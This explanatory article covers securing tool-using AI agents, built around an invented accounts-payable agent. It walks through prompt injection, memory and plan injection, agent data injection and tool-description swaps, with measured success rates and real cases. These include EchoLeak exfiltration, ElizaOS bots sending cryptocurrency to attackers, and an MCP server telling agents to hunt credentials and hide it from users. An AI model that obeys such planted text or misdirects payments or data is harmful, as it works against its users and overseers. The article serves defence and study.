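# Protecting AI agents from manipulated context and managing their credentials for high-risk actions

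## Background: what an agent reads and what it can do

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool is anything the software can run at the model's request, such as a mailbox search, a database query or a bank transfer. How much harm an agent can do depends largely on the text the model reads and the credentials the software holds. Anyone who writes part of that text has some influence over the model's choices. The credentials are the keys and tokens that make other systems accept the software's requests.

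The number of such tools is rising. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A growing share of these tools act on other systems.

### One invoice, step by step

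Take an invented company whose finance department runs an accounts-payable agent. The agent reads the invoices that suppliers send by email, keeps notes on each supplier and makes 400 payments a day. An invoice for £4,180 from Norland, a packaging supplier, goes through it like this:

1. The host, which is the software around the model, puts together the company's instructions, a description of each tool and a clerk's request to clear the morning's invoices. The model reads all this and outputs a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the mailbox tool and asks for the next unread message.
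2. The host runs the call. It logs in to the mail server with a credential, fetches Norland's email with the invoice, and adds both to what the model will read next.
3. The model runs again on the longer text and outputs calls for the stored notes on Norland and the matching purchase order. The host fetches those too.
4. The model outputs a payment call for £4,180 to the account number on the invoice. The host attaches the company's bank credential and sends the request. The bank's server checks the credential and moves the money.
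5. The bank's confirmation joins the text. The model outputs a note that it has paid Norland, with the account number, and the host saves the note for next time.

The model only produces text, and the host turns that text into a payment, so step 4 is the natural place for a check that does not depend on the model's judgement. Many agents have no such check. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) examined three popular frameworks for building agents (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and found that none of them, by default, stops a call outside the agent's task, leaving that to the developer. Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells such controls, but they based their finding on running the LangGraph case and reading the code of the other two.

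### Who can write to the context

An agent's context is everything the model reads when it chooses its next step. In the invoice agent, different people can write to different parts of the context.

| Part of the context | In the invoice agent | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's instructions | "Pay invoices that match a purchase order" | Staff who configure the agent |
| User's request | "Clear this morning's invoices" | The finance clerk |
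| Tool descriptions | What the mailbox, ledger and bank tools do | Whoever built or hosts the tool, often an outside firm |
| Tool results | Emails, invoices, purchase orders, bank replies | For email, anyone who knows the address |
| Stored notes | Each supplier's bank details and past payments | The model, from what it has read |
| History and summaries | Earlier steps, shortened when they grow too long | The host and the model, from all of the above |

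Outsiders can influence the bottom two rows, even though both look internal. Suppose someone sends a false email saying that Norland has changed banks, and the model copies the new account number into its notes. Next month the model will read that number from the company's own records, which won't show that it came from an outsider. Summaries carry the same risk, since the model writes them from a history that includes the emails.

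All these parts reach the model as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments a language model processes. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with a database. A programmer can send a database commands and data separately, and the database engine will then never run the data as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token from everything so far, so an instruction in an invoice is the same kind of input as an instruction from the company.

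Context manipulation means changing any part of an agent's context so that the agent acts for someone other than its user or operator. Hiding an instruction in content the agent reads is usually called prompt injection. Placing a false or hostile record in what the agent stores between sessions is called memory poisoning.

### Identity, permission and the credentials that carry them

When the payment request arrives, the bank has to check who sent it and whether the sender is allowed to make it. The first check is authentication. The *Glossary* in the digital identity guidelines from NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as proving possession and control of something tied to an account, such as a password or a key. The second check is authorisation, the decision to grant access. The bank may authenticate the company's agent and still refuse to authorise a transfer from the payroll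 account.

Authorisation is usually coarse. Surapani and colleagues point out that a permission such as "send email" specifies no task or recipient. Similarly, a permission to make payments does not restrict an agent to paying money the company owes.

In writing on agents, a credential often means any data that another system accepts as proof of identity or permission. The oldest kind, the password, suits programs badly. *OAuth 2.0* (Hardt, 2012), the specification of a widely used system for granting limited access, lists problems with giving a user's password to an application. The application has to store the password, gains far more access than it needs, and loses that access only when the user changes the password, which cuts off every other application too. An API key, a long string that a service issues to a program, avoids sharing a person's password, but many keys give access to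 a whole account and stay valid until someone revokes them.

OAuth replaces the shared password with tokens. An access token accompanies each request and grants limited permissions for a limited time. When it expires, the program sends a longer-lived refresh token to the server that issued it and receives a new access token. The refresh token is therefore more valuable to a thief. In guidance published in January 2025, the IETF, the internet's main standards body, warned that a thief can use a stolen refresh token to get new access tokens for everything the user granted.

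API keys and ordinary access tokens are bearer credentials, which work for whoever holds them. A sender-constrained token works only with a private key, a secret number that stays with the rightful user. The receiving server requires fresh proof that the sender holds that key. A certificate is a public document in which a trusted authority vouches that a certain public key belongs to a certain name. An attacker who copies a certificate gains nothing without the matching private key.

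Related mathematics can show whether data has changed. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string called a digest, and NIST notes that changing a single bit of the data produces a completely different digest. If the company records the digest of Norland's invoice on arrival and the invoice still produces the same digest at payment time, the invoice has not changed. The digest does not show who wrote the invoice. Anyone can compute a digest, so a forger who can replace both the invoice and the recorded digest goes unnoticed.

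A message authentication code adds a secret key that two parties share. A valid code shows that the data is unaltered and that someone with the key produced it, but it cannot prove to an outsider which of the two parties that was. A digital signature removes this ambiguity by using two keys. Norland signs with a private key that only Norland holds, and anyone can check the signature with the public key, so Norland cannot easily deny having sent the invoice. But a signature does not protect against replay, so the same signed invoice, sent twice, passes the check both times. None of these methods shows that the invoice's contents are true.

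### High-risk actions

A high-risk action is hard or impossible to undo, such as a payment, a deletion, a disclosure or a change of access rights. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released joint guidance on agents on 1 May with the National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. According to TechInformed, the guidance calls for human approval of a similar set of actions, those that are high-impact or hard to reverse, such as system resets and the deletion of critical records. CyberScoop reports that the guidance makes system designers, not the agent, responsible for deciding which actions need approval. That seems right, since text that can cause a model to make a payment can presumably also cause it to classify the payment as harmless.

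*OpenAI Agent Design Patterns*, a summary of OpenAI's advice to developers, describes a scheme that rates each tool as low, medium or high risk based on the reversibility of its actions, its level of access and its financial impact.

For the invoice agent, reading an email is low-risk. Saving a note is riskier than it looks. Anyone can delete the note, but a false account number in it may misdirect a payment a month later. The payment itself is high-risk because the bank may be unable to recover the money once the recipient has moved it on. Payments are also the agent's routine work. At 400 payments in an eight-hour day, it takes this high-risk action every 72 seconds, which makes it hard for a person to review each one without rushing.

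### The confused deputy

A program can stay within its permissions and still do damage on someone else's behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" of this happening at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Staff had given the compiler, the program that translates source code, permission to write to the system directory where it was stored so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

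The user had no right to access that file, but the request came from the compiler. Hardy argues that the compiler drew authority from both the user who ran it and the staff who installed it, and could not indicate which source a given request relied on. Checking for forbidden file names would not have helped much, since the directory held other sensitive files and some users had good reason to write there. Hardy proposes using capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would not have a capability for it.

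The invoice agent is in the compiler's position, because its permission to pay comes from the company while the account number comes from whoever wrote the email. Surapani and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox and one message contains text that requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the task was only to read, and the payment goes through on a valid credential. The bank can authenticate the caller but cannot tell that a stranger's email prompted the call. *AIRGuard* (2026) calls this error "authority confusion", which means treating content that an attacker has influenced as sufficient reason to act. An email address in a document or an account number on an invoice can be valid and still belong to someone who should receive nothing.

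*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses "confused deputy" more narrowly, for cases where a legitimate user obtains data through the agent that the user may not see, such as an employee who asks for everyone's salaries. This usage excludes the false invoice, because the clerk who started the task is allowed to pay suppliers and the attack comes from a third party.

It is debatable whether Hardy's remedy, capabilities, also works for language models. David C argues that designers can fix an ordinary confused deputy but can only reduce the risk from a language model, which is "inherently confusable". Surapani and colleagues are more hopeful about capabilities, which in principle remove the problem, though they found no agent framework that enforces them from end to end. The two positions are fairly close, since designers can limit the payments a model can choose from even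 if its choice can still be influenced. David C also recommends safeguards outside the model that constrain its actions.

Choosing the constraint is the hard part. David C relays a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose information it processes. Strictly applied, the rule would stop the invoice agent from paying anyone, because strangers can write to its inbox. A useful version has to let the agent make some payments in response to outsiders' invoices but not others.

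### Credential theft and misuse in place

The user at Tymshare never obtained the compiler's permission to write to the system directory, but the compiler used that permission on the user's behalf. An attacker has two ways to exploit the invoice agent's power to pay. Credential theft means copying the credential and using it from elsewhere. Misuse in place means steering the agent into using its own valid credential for the attacker's purpose. This second kind of attack is older than language models. NIST's glossary describes a web attack in which a customer logged in to a bank clicks a malicious link in an email and unknowingly authorises a large transfer, without the attacker ever learning the password.

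Suppose first that a thief finds the agent's bank token in a carelessly stored log file and sends payment requests from another machine. If the token is sender-constrained, the requests fail because the bank requires proof of the private key, which the thief doesn't have. If it is a bearer token that expires after five minutes, the thief can use it for at most five minutes.

Suppose the attacker leaves the token alone and emails an invoice in Norland's name, with a different account number and a line telling the model that the change is approved. The model outputs the payment call, and the host attaches the token and the correct proof of the private key, from the correct machine. The sender constraint doesn't stop the payment because the sender is genuine. The five-minute expiry doesn't help either, because the host obtains a fresh token whenever it needs one. If the credential were replaced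 every hour, the false payment would simply go out on the new one. *From Thinker to Society* (2026) concludes more generally that identity-based defences fail here because the agent itself does the harm, using legitimate credentials. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) likewise observes that the attacker doesn't need to steal credentials or bypass access control.

Similarly, a defense against manipulated context may not stop someone from using a stolen credential. If the host compares every account number with a list of approved suppliers before it sends a payment, it will block the false invoice. But it won't stop a thief who has copied the bearer token, because the thief sends requests directly to the bank, bypassing the host.

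Dantuluri and Sundi sort defences by this distinction. They list sender-constrained credentials and rotation (regularly replacing credentials) as defences against theft alone. They list narrower permissions as a defence against the confused deputy, but these also help after a theft because they cut the credential's reach, the set of actions and data it opens to whoever uses it. A token that can only be used to pay approved accounts, up to £5,000 per payment, limits a thief and a manipulated agent equally. A false invoice could still trigger a second payment of £4,180 to the real Norland.

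Some attacks combine the two. According to the IETF's guidance, sender constraints no longer protect a token when an attacker gets both the token and its key, as can happen when the client software is compromised. If the key is stored in a protected module that never releases it, the attacker can use the token only while they have access to that module. Attackers can also use prompt injection to steal a token. If the bank token is in a file that one of the agent's tools can read, an attacker can add a line to an invoice telling the model to email the file to an outside address. A sender constraint would then help prevent the attacker from using the stolen token.

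## How an agent's context is manipulated

An attacker who wants the invoice agent to pay the wrong account has to get text into its context. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent's context at any moment into four parts, c = (p, d, k, h), where p is what users ask, d is external data such as emails and web pages, k is fixed knowledge from the developer, and h is stored history. An attack adds some text δ to one of these parts, so that an action the agent would hardly ever take on the clean context becomes likely. An altered tool description, for instance, would count as a change to k. The parts differ in who can write to them and in how long a change lasts.

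### Instructions in retrieved content

External data is the easiest part of the context for an attacker to reach. Anyone who knows the invoice agent's address can email it an instruction meant for the model. If the model follows the instruction, the agent does something the clerk never asked for, such as forwarding the supplier list. The effect usually lasts for one task, because the host builds a new context for the next one. But the email stays in the mailbox, and the model could follow the instruction whenever the agent retrieves the email again.

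EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, exposed a widely used product to this kind of attack. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats and adding the results to the model's context. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at the security firm Aim extracted data from Copilot by sending an employee one email from outside the company. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a question and the search retrieved the email, its text led the model to take the most sensitive information from its context and put it in a web address in its answer. The employee's browser contacted that address automatically, which sent the information to the attacker. Anything in the context could leak, including earlier chat messages and retrieved files.

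Copilot's classifier for catching injected instructions let the email through because the text read like a request to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the public learned of it on 11 June. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, so the case shows only that a production system was open to attack. Copilot is another confused deputy in this attack, since it uses the employee's access to fetch files for an outsider.

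Attackers can use the same route to make an agent send them money. Patlan and colleagues tested ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. Bots built with it manage more than $25 million. The researchers gave a bot a wallet and an account on X, then posted a reply asking it to send 0.001 ether to an account they controlled. The bot sent the money, first on a test network and then on the main Ethereum network. ElizaOS hides the wallet's private key from the model, but the researchers didn't need the key because the bot used it for them.

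The researchers then put tags around replies from X and told the model to treat anything inside them as data. This stopped the attack, but no wording of the defence stopped a similar request when the bot's owner had just made a genuine transfer through another channel. The model treated another transfer as routine when one was already in the history.

### Stored memory

That failure led the researchers to attack the conversation history. ElizaOS keeps the conversations of all its users, on every platform, in one database and loads recent entries into the context. The researchers posted a message on Discord that ended in a harmless question about flowers. The rest imitated the agent's own records and included an apparent agreement to send all transfers to one address. The agent answered only the question, but the host saved the whole message. When a user on X later asked the agent to transfer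 money on a test network, it sent the money to the attacker's address instead of the one the user gave.

Patlan and colleagues call this indirect memory injection, because the agent itself saves the false record. In the direct version, the attacker has write access to the database. When they tested this version, a single added record redirected a transfer made by another cryptocurrency agent. In both versions, the effect lasts until someone finds and removes the record, and it can reach users who have never had contact with the attacker. In the invoice agent, the obvious target is the notes on suppliers, where a false record may seem more reliable as it ages.

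For the 2026 conference version of the paper, Patlan and colleagues measured how often false memories work. Their benchmark, CrAIBench, has 166 cryptocurrency tasks and 685 attacks. They ran the multi-step tasks on four models from OpenAI and Anthropic and placed the same core text either in the data a tool returned or in the agent's memory. They gave the prompt injections an advantage by adding an urgent heading and the names of the user and the model, while the false memories had only a neutral introduction. Memory injection still succeeded more often on every model. On Claude Sonnet 3.7, the strongest of the four, prompt injection almost never worked and memory injection worked 55.1% of the time. System prompts that urged caution, or required the user's confirmation before any transaction, weakened prompt injection considerably but often failed against false memories. The best of three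 commercial and academic detectors missed about half of the false memories.

The 55.1% is the success rate once a false record has been saved and retrieved, because the researchers put the false memories directly into the context. In practice, an attacker could fail at saving the record or at getting it retrieved. The memories also reached the model alongside the user's request, while the prompt injections came in tool results, so part of the gap may be due to position. Still, memory is useful to an attacker largely because of its position, since agents are built to rely on their own records.

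Training helped more than prompting did. Fine-tuning a small open model, Qwen-2.5-14B, on blockchain requests with and without false memories cut the attack success rate from 85.1% to 1.7%. The model also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before. But the test covered only 121 attacks on 31 single-step tasks, and the training examples came from the same field and used the same type of attack as the test. It is unclear whether the resistance would carry over to an agent that works through a long job and encounters an unfamiliar kind of false record.

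### History and plans kept on the client

Chat services such as ChatGPT and Claude keep conversation history on the provider's servers, where outsiders cannot easily change it. Many agents keep theirs on the user's computer or with a third-party storage service, where the storage provider, an intruder in its systems or the maker of a malicious browser extension might alter it. *Context manipulation attacks* (Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues, 2025) cites a publicly accessible database of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which exposed chat histories, API keys and internal access tokens. The incident shows that outsiders can reach stored histories, but not that anyone altered them.

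Other software on the user's machine may be able to forge the user's request. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the firm Manifold Security found that any browser extension could make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail by faking a mouse click. Claude for Chrome did not check whether the click was real.

Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues studied attacks that change only an agent's stored record. They tested two open-source web-browsing agents, Browser-use and Agent-E, both running mainly on GPT-4o. Browser-use chooses one step at a time from the user's goal and its record of past steps. Agent-E has a planner that writes a list of steps and a second component that carries them out. Agent-E keeps no history between sessions that an attacker could corrupt, but its planner keeps consulting the plan while it works. The researchers therefore added steps to the plan,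 an attack they call plan injection. Its effect lasts until the task ends.

Some of the injected steps had nothing to do with the task, and others shared only its topic. The most elaborate ones, which the researchers call context-chained, led gradually from the user's goal to the attacker's. For example, an agent looking up a recipe would search for restaurants serving the dish, retrieve the user's address to find the nearest one, and then send the address to an outside site.

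On Agent-E, unrelated steps never succeeded in stealing personal data. Steps on the same topic succeeded in 35.6% of attempts, and context-chained steps, which link the two goals, succeeded in 53.3%. The type of task mattered even more. The agent complied 94.7% of the time when the injected steps told it which opinion to give, but only 18.7% of the time when they told it to state a false fact. Each category had only 15 scenarios, most of them run five times, so the percentages are rough, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance. An agent that recommends suppliers is probably easier to steer this way than one that matches invoice totals to purchase orders.

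A second test compared plan injection with prompt injection on 45 browsing tasks in which the attacker sought the user's name, date of birth and address. Without defences, both succeeded more than 80% of the time. Prompt injection became far less effective once retrieved text was tagged as data and safety guidance was added to the system prompt, even when every page the agent retrieved contained hostile text. Plan injection, using a single change to the stored plan or history, still succeeded in 46% of attempts on Agent-E and up to 63% on Browser-use.

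Patlan and colleagues report that attacks on an agent's stored plan succeed up to three times as often as comparable prompt attacks. The gap is that large only when defences are on, because without them both attacks succeed more than 80% of the time. Putting tags around web pages doesn't protect a plan that the agent loads from its own storage. The experiment also assumes that the attacker can already write to that storage, which is much harder than sending an email.

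### False data with no instruction

Some attacks don't tell the model to do anything. The simplest is a lie, such as an invoice in Norland's name with someone else's account number. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues describe a version that targets trading agents, in which an attacker uses many fake accounts to praise a token, waits for agents that follow social media to buy it, and sells at the inflated price. The model may correctly read such posts as the opinions of strangers but still make the mistake of trading on them.

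A second type of attack makes the model misread where data came from. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls this agent data injection. It is possible because a tool result mixes trusted and untrusted data. In an email, for example, the mail service fills in the sender's address, while the sender writes the body. The attacker's text always arrives in the untrusted data. In ordinary prompt injection, the model responds much as it would if that text were part of its instructions. In agent data injection, it responds much as it would if the text were part of the trusted data, so the agent keeps working on the user's task but treats the attacker's text as a fact supplied by the system.

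Suppose the clerk tells the invoice agent to accept new bank details only from Norland's known address. An attacker sends an email from another address, and the model mistakes part of its body for a separate email from Norland's address. The model then follows the clerk's rule and changes the account number. The false email affects only this task unless the agent copies the number into its notes.

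Choi and colleagues found this weakness in products already in use:

- In three web agents, including Claude in Chrome, a product review could make the agent click "Buy Now" while it was trying to open more reviews. ChatGPT Atlas resisted because it labels page elements with random identifiers that the attacker can't predict.
- In three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI), a stranger's comment could pass for one by a project's maintainer, and the agent would run the stranger's command on the developer's computer.
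- The same coding agents could accept hostile code because a false record in its description made it appear that they had already inspected it.

The coding agents asked the developer for approval first, but the explanation they showed was based on the same false data. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have acknowledged the reports.

In the first test, six models received a single tool result and a simple question about it, such as who wrote the first comment. They returned the attacker's data in 31.3% to 43.3% of attacks on JSON, a common format for structured data, and in 33.3% to 100% of attacks on web pages. The second test consisted of 108 attacks on a complete agent based on GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, using an adapted version of the AgentDojo test suite.

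| Defence added to the agent | Successful data injections |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| Classifier that screens incoming text | 50.0% |
| Second model that compares actions with the user's request | 45.4% |
| Plan fixed before the agent reads outside data | 40.7% |
| Random labels on data fields | 28.7% |
| Separate model for reading untrusted data | 25.0% |
| The same, with tracking of where data goes | 23.1% |
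| Rules limiting each tool call | 22.2% |
| Strict version of the data tracking | 0% |

Strict tracking stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, down from 86.5%. The looser version did worse than its design should allow because a bug let some data lose its label. Tool-call rules cut the attack's success rate by more than half, and random labels cut it by about 40%. The agent still completed over 80% of its tasks with either of these two defences.

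Ordinary prompt injection succeeded in at most 0.7% of cases on the same agent, and in 0.2% with no added defence. Developers have had time to harden models against the 935 prompt injections, which came with the existing test suite, so these low rates don't show that prompt injection is nearly solved. Choi and colleagues wrote the data attacks for this study. They also assumed that the attacker knows the format in which the agent receives data. This is realistic for open-source tools, but the format is harder to learn when it exists only on a provider's servers.

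### Why the model cannot reliably tell the parts apart

The host tries to show the model where each part of the context begins and ends by using brackets, quotation marks, tags and field names. These marks are text in the same sequence as everything else, so an attacker can write them too. In ordinary software, a parser applies fixed rules to such marks. For example, a quotation mark that the mail tool has flagged as part of a message can't end the message. A language model has only learned that certain marks usually go with certain boundaries, so text that closely resembles a boundary mark can have the same effect as a real one.

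Choi and colleagues tested how closely an attack must imitate the real boundary marks of the JSON format. They replaced the marks with various imitations, including symbols that have no role in JSON, and between 35.8% and 43.3% of the attacks still worked on GPT-5.2. Filtering out only the real marks is therefore not enough. When the researchers removed a wide range of symbols instead, few attacks got through, but the models answered fewer ordinary questions correctly because web addresses and file names need many of the same symbols.

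The source of a stored record is even harder to identify. A note the model based on a stranger's email may be worded exactly like one based on a signed contract, so even a careful reading won't reveal where it came from.

Even with better boundaries, an agent would still have difficulty with invoices. An invoice is both data and something like an instruction, because it requests payment to a certain account and the agent is supposed to act on it if it is genuine. EchoLeak's email got past the classifier for a related reason, since requests to employees are normal in email. A model that never took orders from its data would still need some way to know whether Norland had really changed banks, and the email can't prove that it had.

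### Attacks outside the laboratory

The attacks researchers have found on public websites are mostly crude. Google searched Common Crawl, an archive that adds two to three billion pages in each monthly snapshot, for known prompt injection phrases. It used its Gemini model to sort the matches and had people check the results. Most of the genuine injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or notes meant to steer AI readers or keep them away. A small number tried to steal data and some tried to delete files, but they looked like experiments and didn't use the more advanced methods researchers had already published. Detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

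The search would have missed unusual wording, and the archive leaves out most social media. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covers another search, by the security firm Forcepoint, that found working injections on public sites. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* reports more live examples.

Companies already use memory poisoning for marketing. Microsoft (2026) examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, meant to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. Many were embedded in "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a prefilled request to write a summary and remember the company as a trusted source. Because the instruction arrives as the user's own request, a defence that treats only retrieved content as untrusted won't catch it.

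All the companies were real businesses, in fields including health and finance. Free tools for making such buttons are available. Microsoft counted attempts, not successes. It says that the effect varies between assistants and has changed as their protections have improved.

Neither count is much help in assessing the invoice agent's main risk. Google searched public pages, and Microsoft looked for links that open an assistant. A false invoice sent to one company's mailbox, with a plausible account number and no instructions, would not appear in either count.

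## Signing and hashing what enters the context

A language model can't reliably tell where a piece of text came from, but the host can check some of the text before the model reads it. An integrity check tests whether data is unaltered and comes from the source it names. It relies on arithmetic and keys, so persuasive wording doesn't help an attacker pass it. But it works only if someone signed the data or recorded its hash beforehand. For the invoice agent, that is feasible for the clerk's requests, the tool descriptions and the stored notes, but mostly not for invoices from strangers.

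### Signed requests from the user

Suppose the company wants proof that a request came from the clerk. A signature could provide it like this:

1. The clerk's own device combines the words "Clear this morning's invoices" with the clerk's identity, the name of the agent, an expiry time and a nonce, which is a number used only once.
2. The device signs all of this with a private key that never leaves it.
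3. The host looks up the clerk's public key in a list that the company maintains, then checks the signature, the expiry time and the nonce.
4. If every check passes, the host adds the request to the context. If any check fails, the host stops the task and alerts someone.

Engineers call the last rule failing closed. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) applies it to tool calls. Each call needs a manifest M, a structured description of the requested action, which the system tests against yes-or-no rules covering matters such as authorisation, freshness and formatting. The combined result, C(M) = r₁(M) ∧ r₂(M) ∧ … ∧ rₖ(M), is true only if M satisfies every rule. Otherwise the system won't sign the manifest, and the call cannot run without a signature. A host that only logged a warning would leave useful evidence but would still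 let the payment go through.

The clerk's signature proves that the clerk asked the agent to pay the morning's invoices, but it doesn't establish which account should receive Norland's money, because the clerk never specified one. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) addresses this gap for agents that sign code and documents. Its system fixes the user's exact request before the agent reads anything from outside. If the user already knows which document needs signing, they also register its digest through a channel that the agent cannot use. If the agent then requests a signature on anything else, the system refuses within a millisecond, without consulting a model. If the document doesn't exist yet, as with a bug fix the agent still has to write, the system has no digest to compare, so it asks a person.

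A clerk who has reviewed a batch of 40 payments could commit to that exact list. But the main reason for having the agent is to work out what the company owes, and in that case the clerk has no list to commit to in advance.

Sambrook and Sovio tested their system on three models that were prone to following injected instructions. Attacks succeeded in 18.1% of 144 runs without protection and in none with it, partly because the system referred uncertain requests to a person. The system also used a second model as a judge. In a separate test, the judge approved a substitute document with a plausible file name in all 60 trials, so the guarantee comes from the digest or the person.

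### Tool descriptions that change after approval

Tool descriptions reach the model before the agent calls any tool. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) calls attacks that exploit this "line jumping". If the host checks a tool's description only when the model calls that tool, the check comes too late to prevent these attacks.

In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs connected an agent to two MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (*WhatsApp MCP Exploited*, 2025). One was a trusted server for WhatsApp messages, and the other offered a harmless tool that returned a fact of the day. After the user approved the harmless tool, its server supplied a different description the second time it started. The new description contained instructions to redirect outgoing WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number and include the user's chat history.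 The agent followed them without calling the fact tool. It still asked the user to confirm the message, but the dialog showed only "Hi" unless the user scrolled far to the right. Some client programs displayed a tool's description when the user first installed the tool but did not notify the user when the description changed.

A server can change a tool's description after the user has approved it. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) calls this a rug pull and recommends pinning, in which the client stores a hash of the approved description, computes the hash again whenever the server sends the description, and blocks the tool if the two differ. MCP leaves this check to each client's developer. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that the protocol has no built-in way to check that a tool is still the one the user approved.

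Attackers have since used the technique outside the laboratory. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a server that offered to format and summarise text. After a client made three tool calls, the server began returning tool descriptions with instructions to look for login keys and cloud credentials and to hide this from the user. A short review before approval would not have found these instructions. In August 2026, someone used a single GitHub account to propose 23 changes to unrelated projects, most of which would have connected the projects to this server. None of the projects had merged the change through GitHub when Fogel checked. The server also included hostile text in its prompt templates, so a client that hashed only the tool list would have missed part of it.

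This is an old kind of flaw, in which something changes after a program checks it but before the program uses it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviewed 39 papers and found that researchers treat such flaws and threats to MCP as separate subjects, although the underlying problem is the same. Hashing should cover the exact bytes that the host is about to give the model, every time they arrive, because checking one copy and loading another allows the same flaw.

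*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes that providers sign each tool's definition, which consists of its name, description, input and output formats, version number and required permissions. The client checks the signature before showing the tool to the user or the model, and rejects the tool if the signature is invalid. It then compares the definition with the one the user last approved. If the version is new, the user must approve it again. If the content has changed but the version number hasn't, the client logs the change as tampering and also requires new approval.

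The signature and the comparison stop different attackers. A signature stops an impostor who copies a bank tool's name and description but lacks the provider's key. It would not have stopped the fact-of-the-day server, whose operator could have signed both descriptions. Comparing the new description with the approved one would have caught the change. The user would then have to read the new text, but Invariant Labs found that many clients show only a simplified version.

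Neither measure covers the tool's code. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues, 2026) describes postmark-mcp, an email tool that worked properly for fifteen releases before its publisher added one line that sent the attacker a copy of every outgoing email. The altered tool reached hundreds of organisations, and the attack did not require a change to the tool's description. If such a tool runs on the company's own machine, the host can hash the whole package and refuse releases that nobody has reviewed. If it runs on the provider's server, the company cannot see the code. Bhatt and colleagues let providers include a hash of the API contract, a formal description of the requests that the server accepts, but a provider can change what the server does with those requests without changing the contract.

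### Hash chains for stored records

Stored notes grow every day, so a single hash of the whole file would need replacing with each new entry. A hash chain handles this by making each entry's hash depend on the one before:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ mᵢ)

Here mᵢ is the i-th entry, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The last hash depends on every entry in the log.

In a toy hash chain, each entry is the last four digits of a supplier's account number. Each hash is calculated by writing the previous hash in front of the entry, dividing by 997 and keeping the remainder. Starting from 0, the first entry, 4821, gives 4821 mod 997 = 833. The second, 3076, gives 8333076 mod 997 = 150, and so on. An attacker then changes Norland's entry from 7715 to 7302.

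| Entry | Supplier | Account ending | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aldous Print | 4821 | 833 | 833 |
| 2 | Brightway Couriers | 3076 | 150 | 150 |
| 3 | Norland | 7715, changed to 7302 | 251 | 835 |
| 4 | Castle Cleaning | 2290 | 847 | 421 |
| 5 | Denholm IT | 6134 | 637 | 818 |

If the attacker changes only the record, the host recomputes 835 for entry 3 but the log contains 251, and the mismatch shows where the problem is. A more careful attacker also replaces the last three hashes with 835, 421 and 818. Anyone can compute a hash, so the log is consistent again. The host can detect the change only if it has kept the original last value, 637, somewhere the attacker can't write, or if a service with its own key signed that value. Detecting deletion requires the same protection, because if the attacker removes entries 4 and 5, the remaining three still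 form a valid chain ending in 251.

The toy function also gives 251 for an account ending in 6718, so an attacker could substitute that account number unnoticed. A real system would use a function such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same digest.

When Norland really changes banks, the host appends a new entry and leaves the old one in place. The chain shows that nobody has altered an entry since the host saved it, but not that the entry was true when saved. In the ElizaOS attack, the host saved the attacker's Discord message as part of the history, so a chain would have preserved the false record. To detect a false entry, the company would need separate evidence of what it records, such as a bank's receipt for a remembered payment.

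### Conversation history that the provider checks

A developer who stores an agent's conversation history sends it back to the model provider with each request, and providers now protect parts of it.

Developers receive Claude's reasoning in thinking blocks. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, each block has a signature field with an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the API uses to verify that Claude generated the block. On its own, the signature protects only the reasoning, so someone could still change the message above the block while leaving the block intact.

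Newer models close much of that gap. Anthropic's support article *Preserved thinking* explains that the API now checks whether the system prompt, tools and earlier messages match those that produced the block. If someone changes an account number in an earlier tool result, the request fails, unless the developer has chosen to have the API drop the affected reasoning and continue. The check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On several other models, including Opus 5.5, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026.

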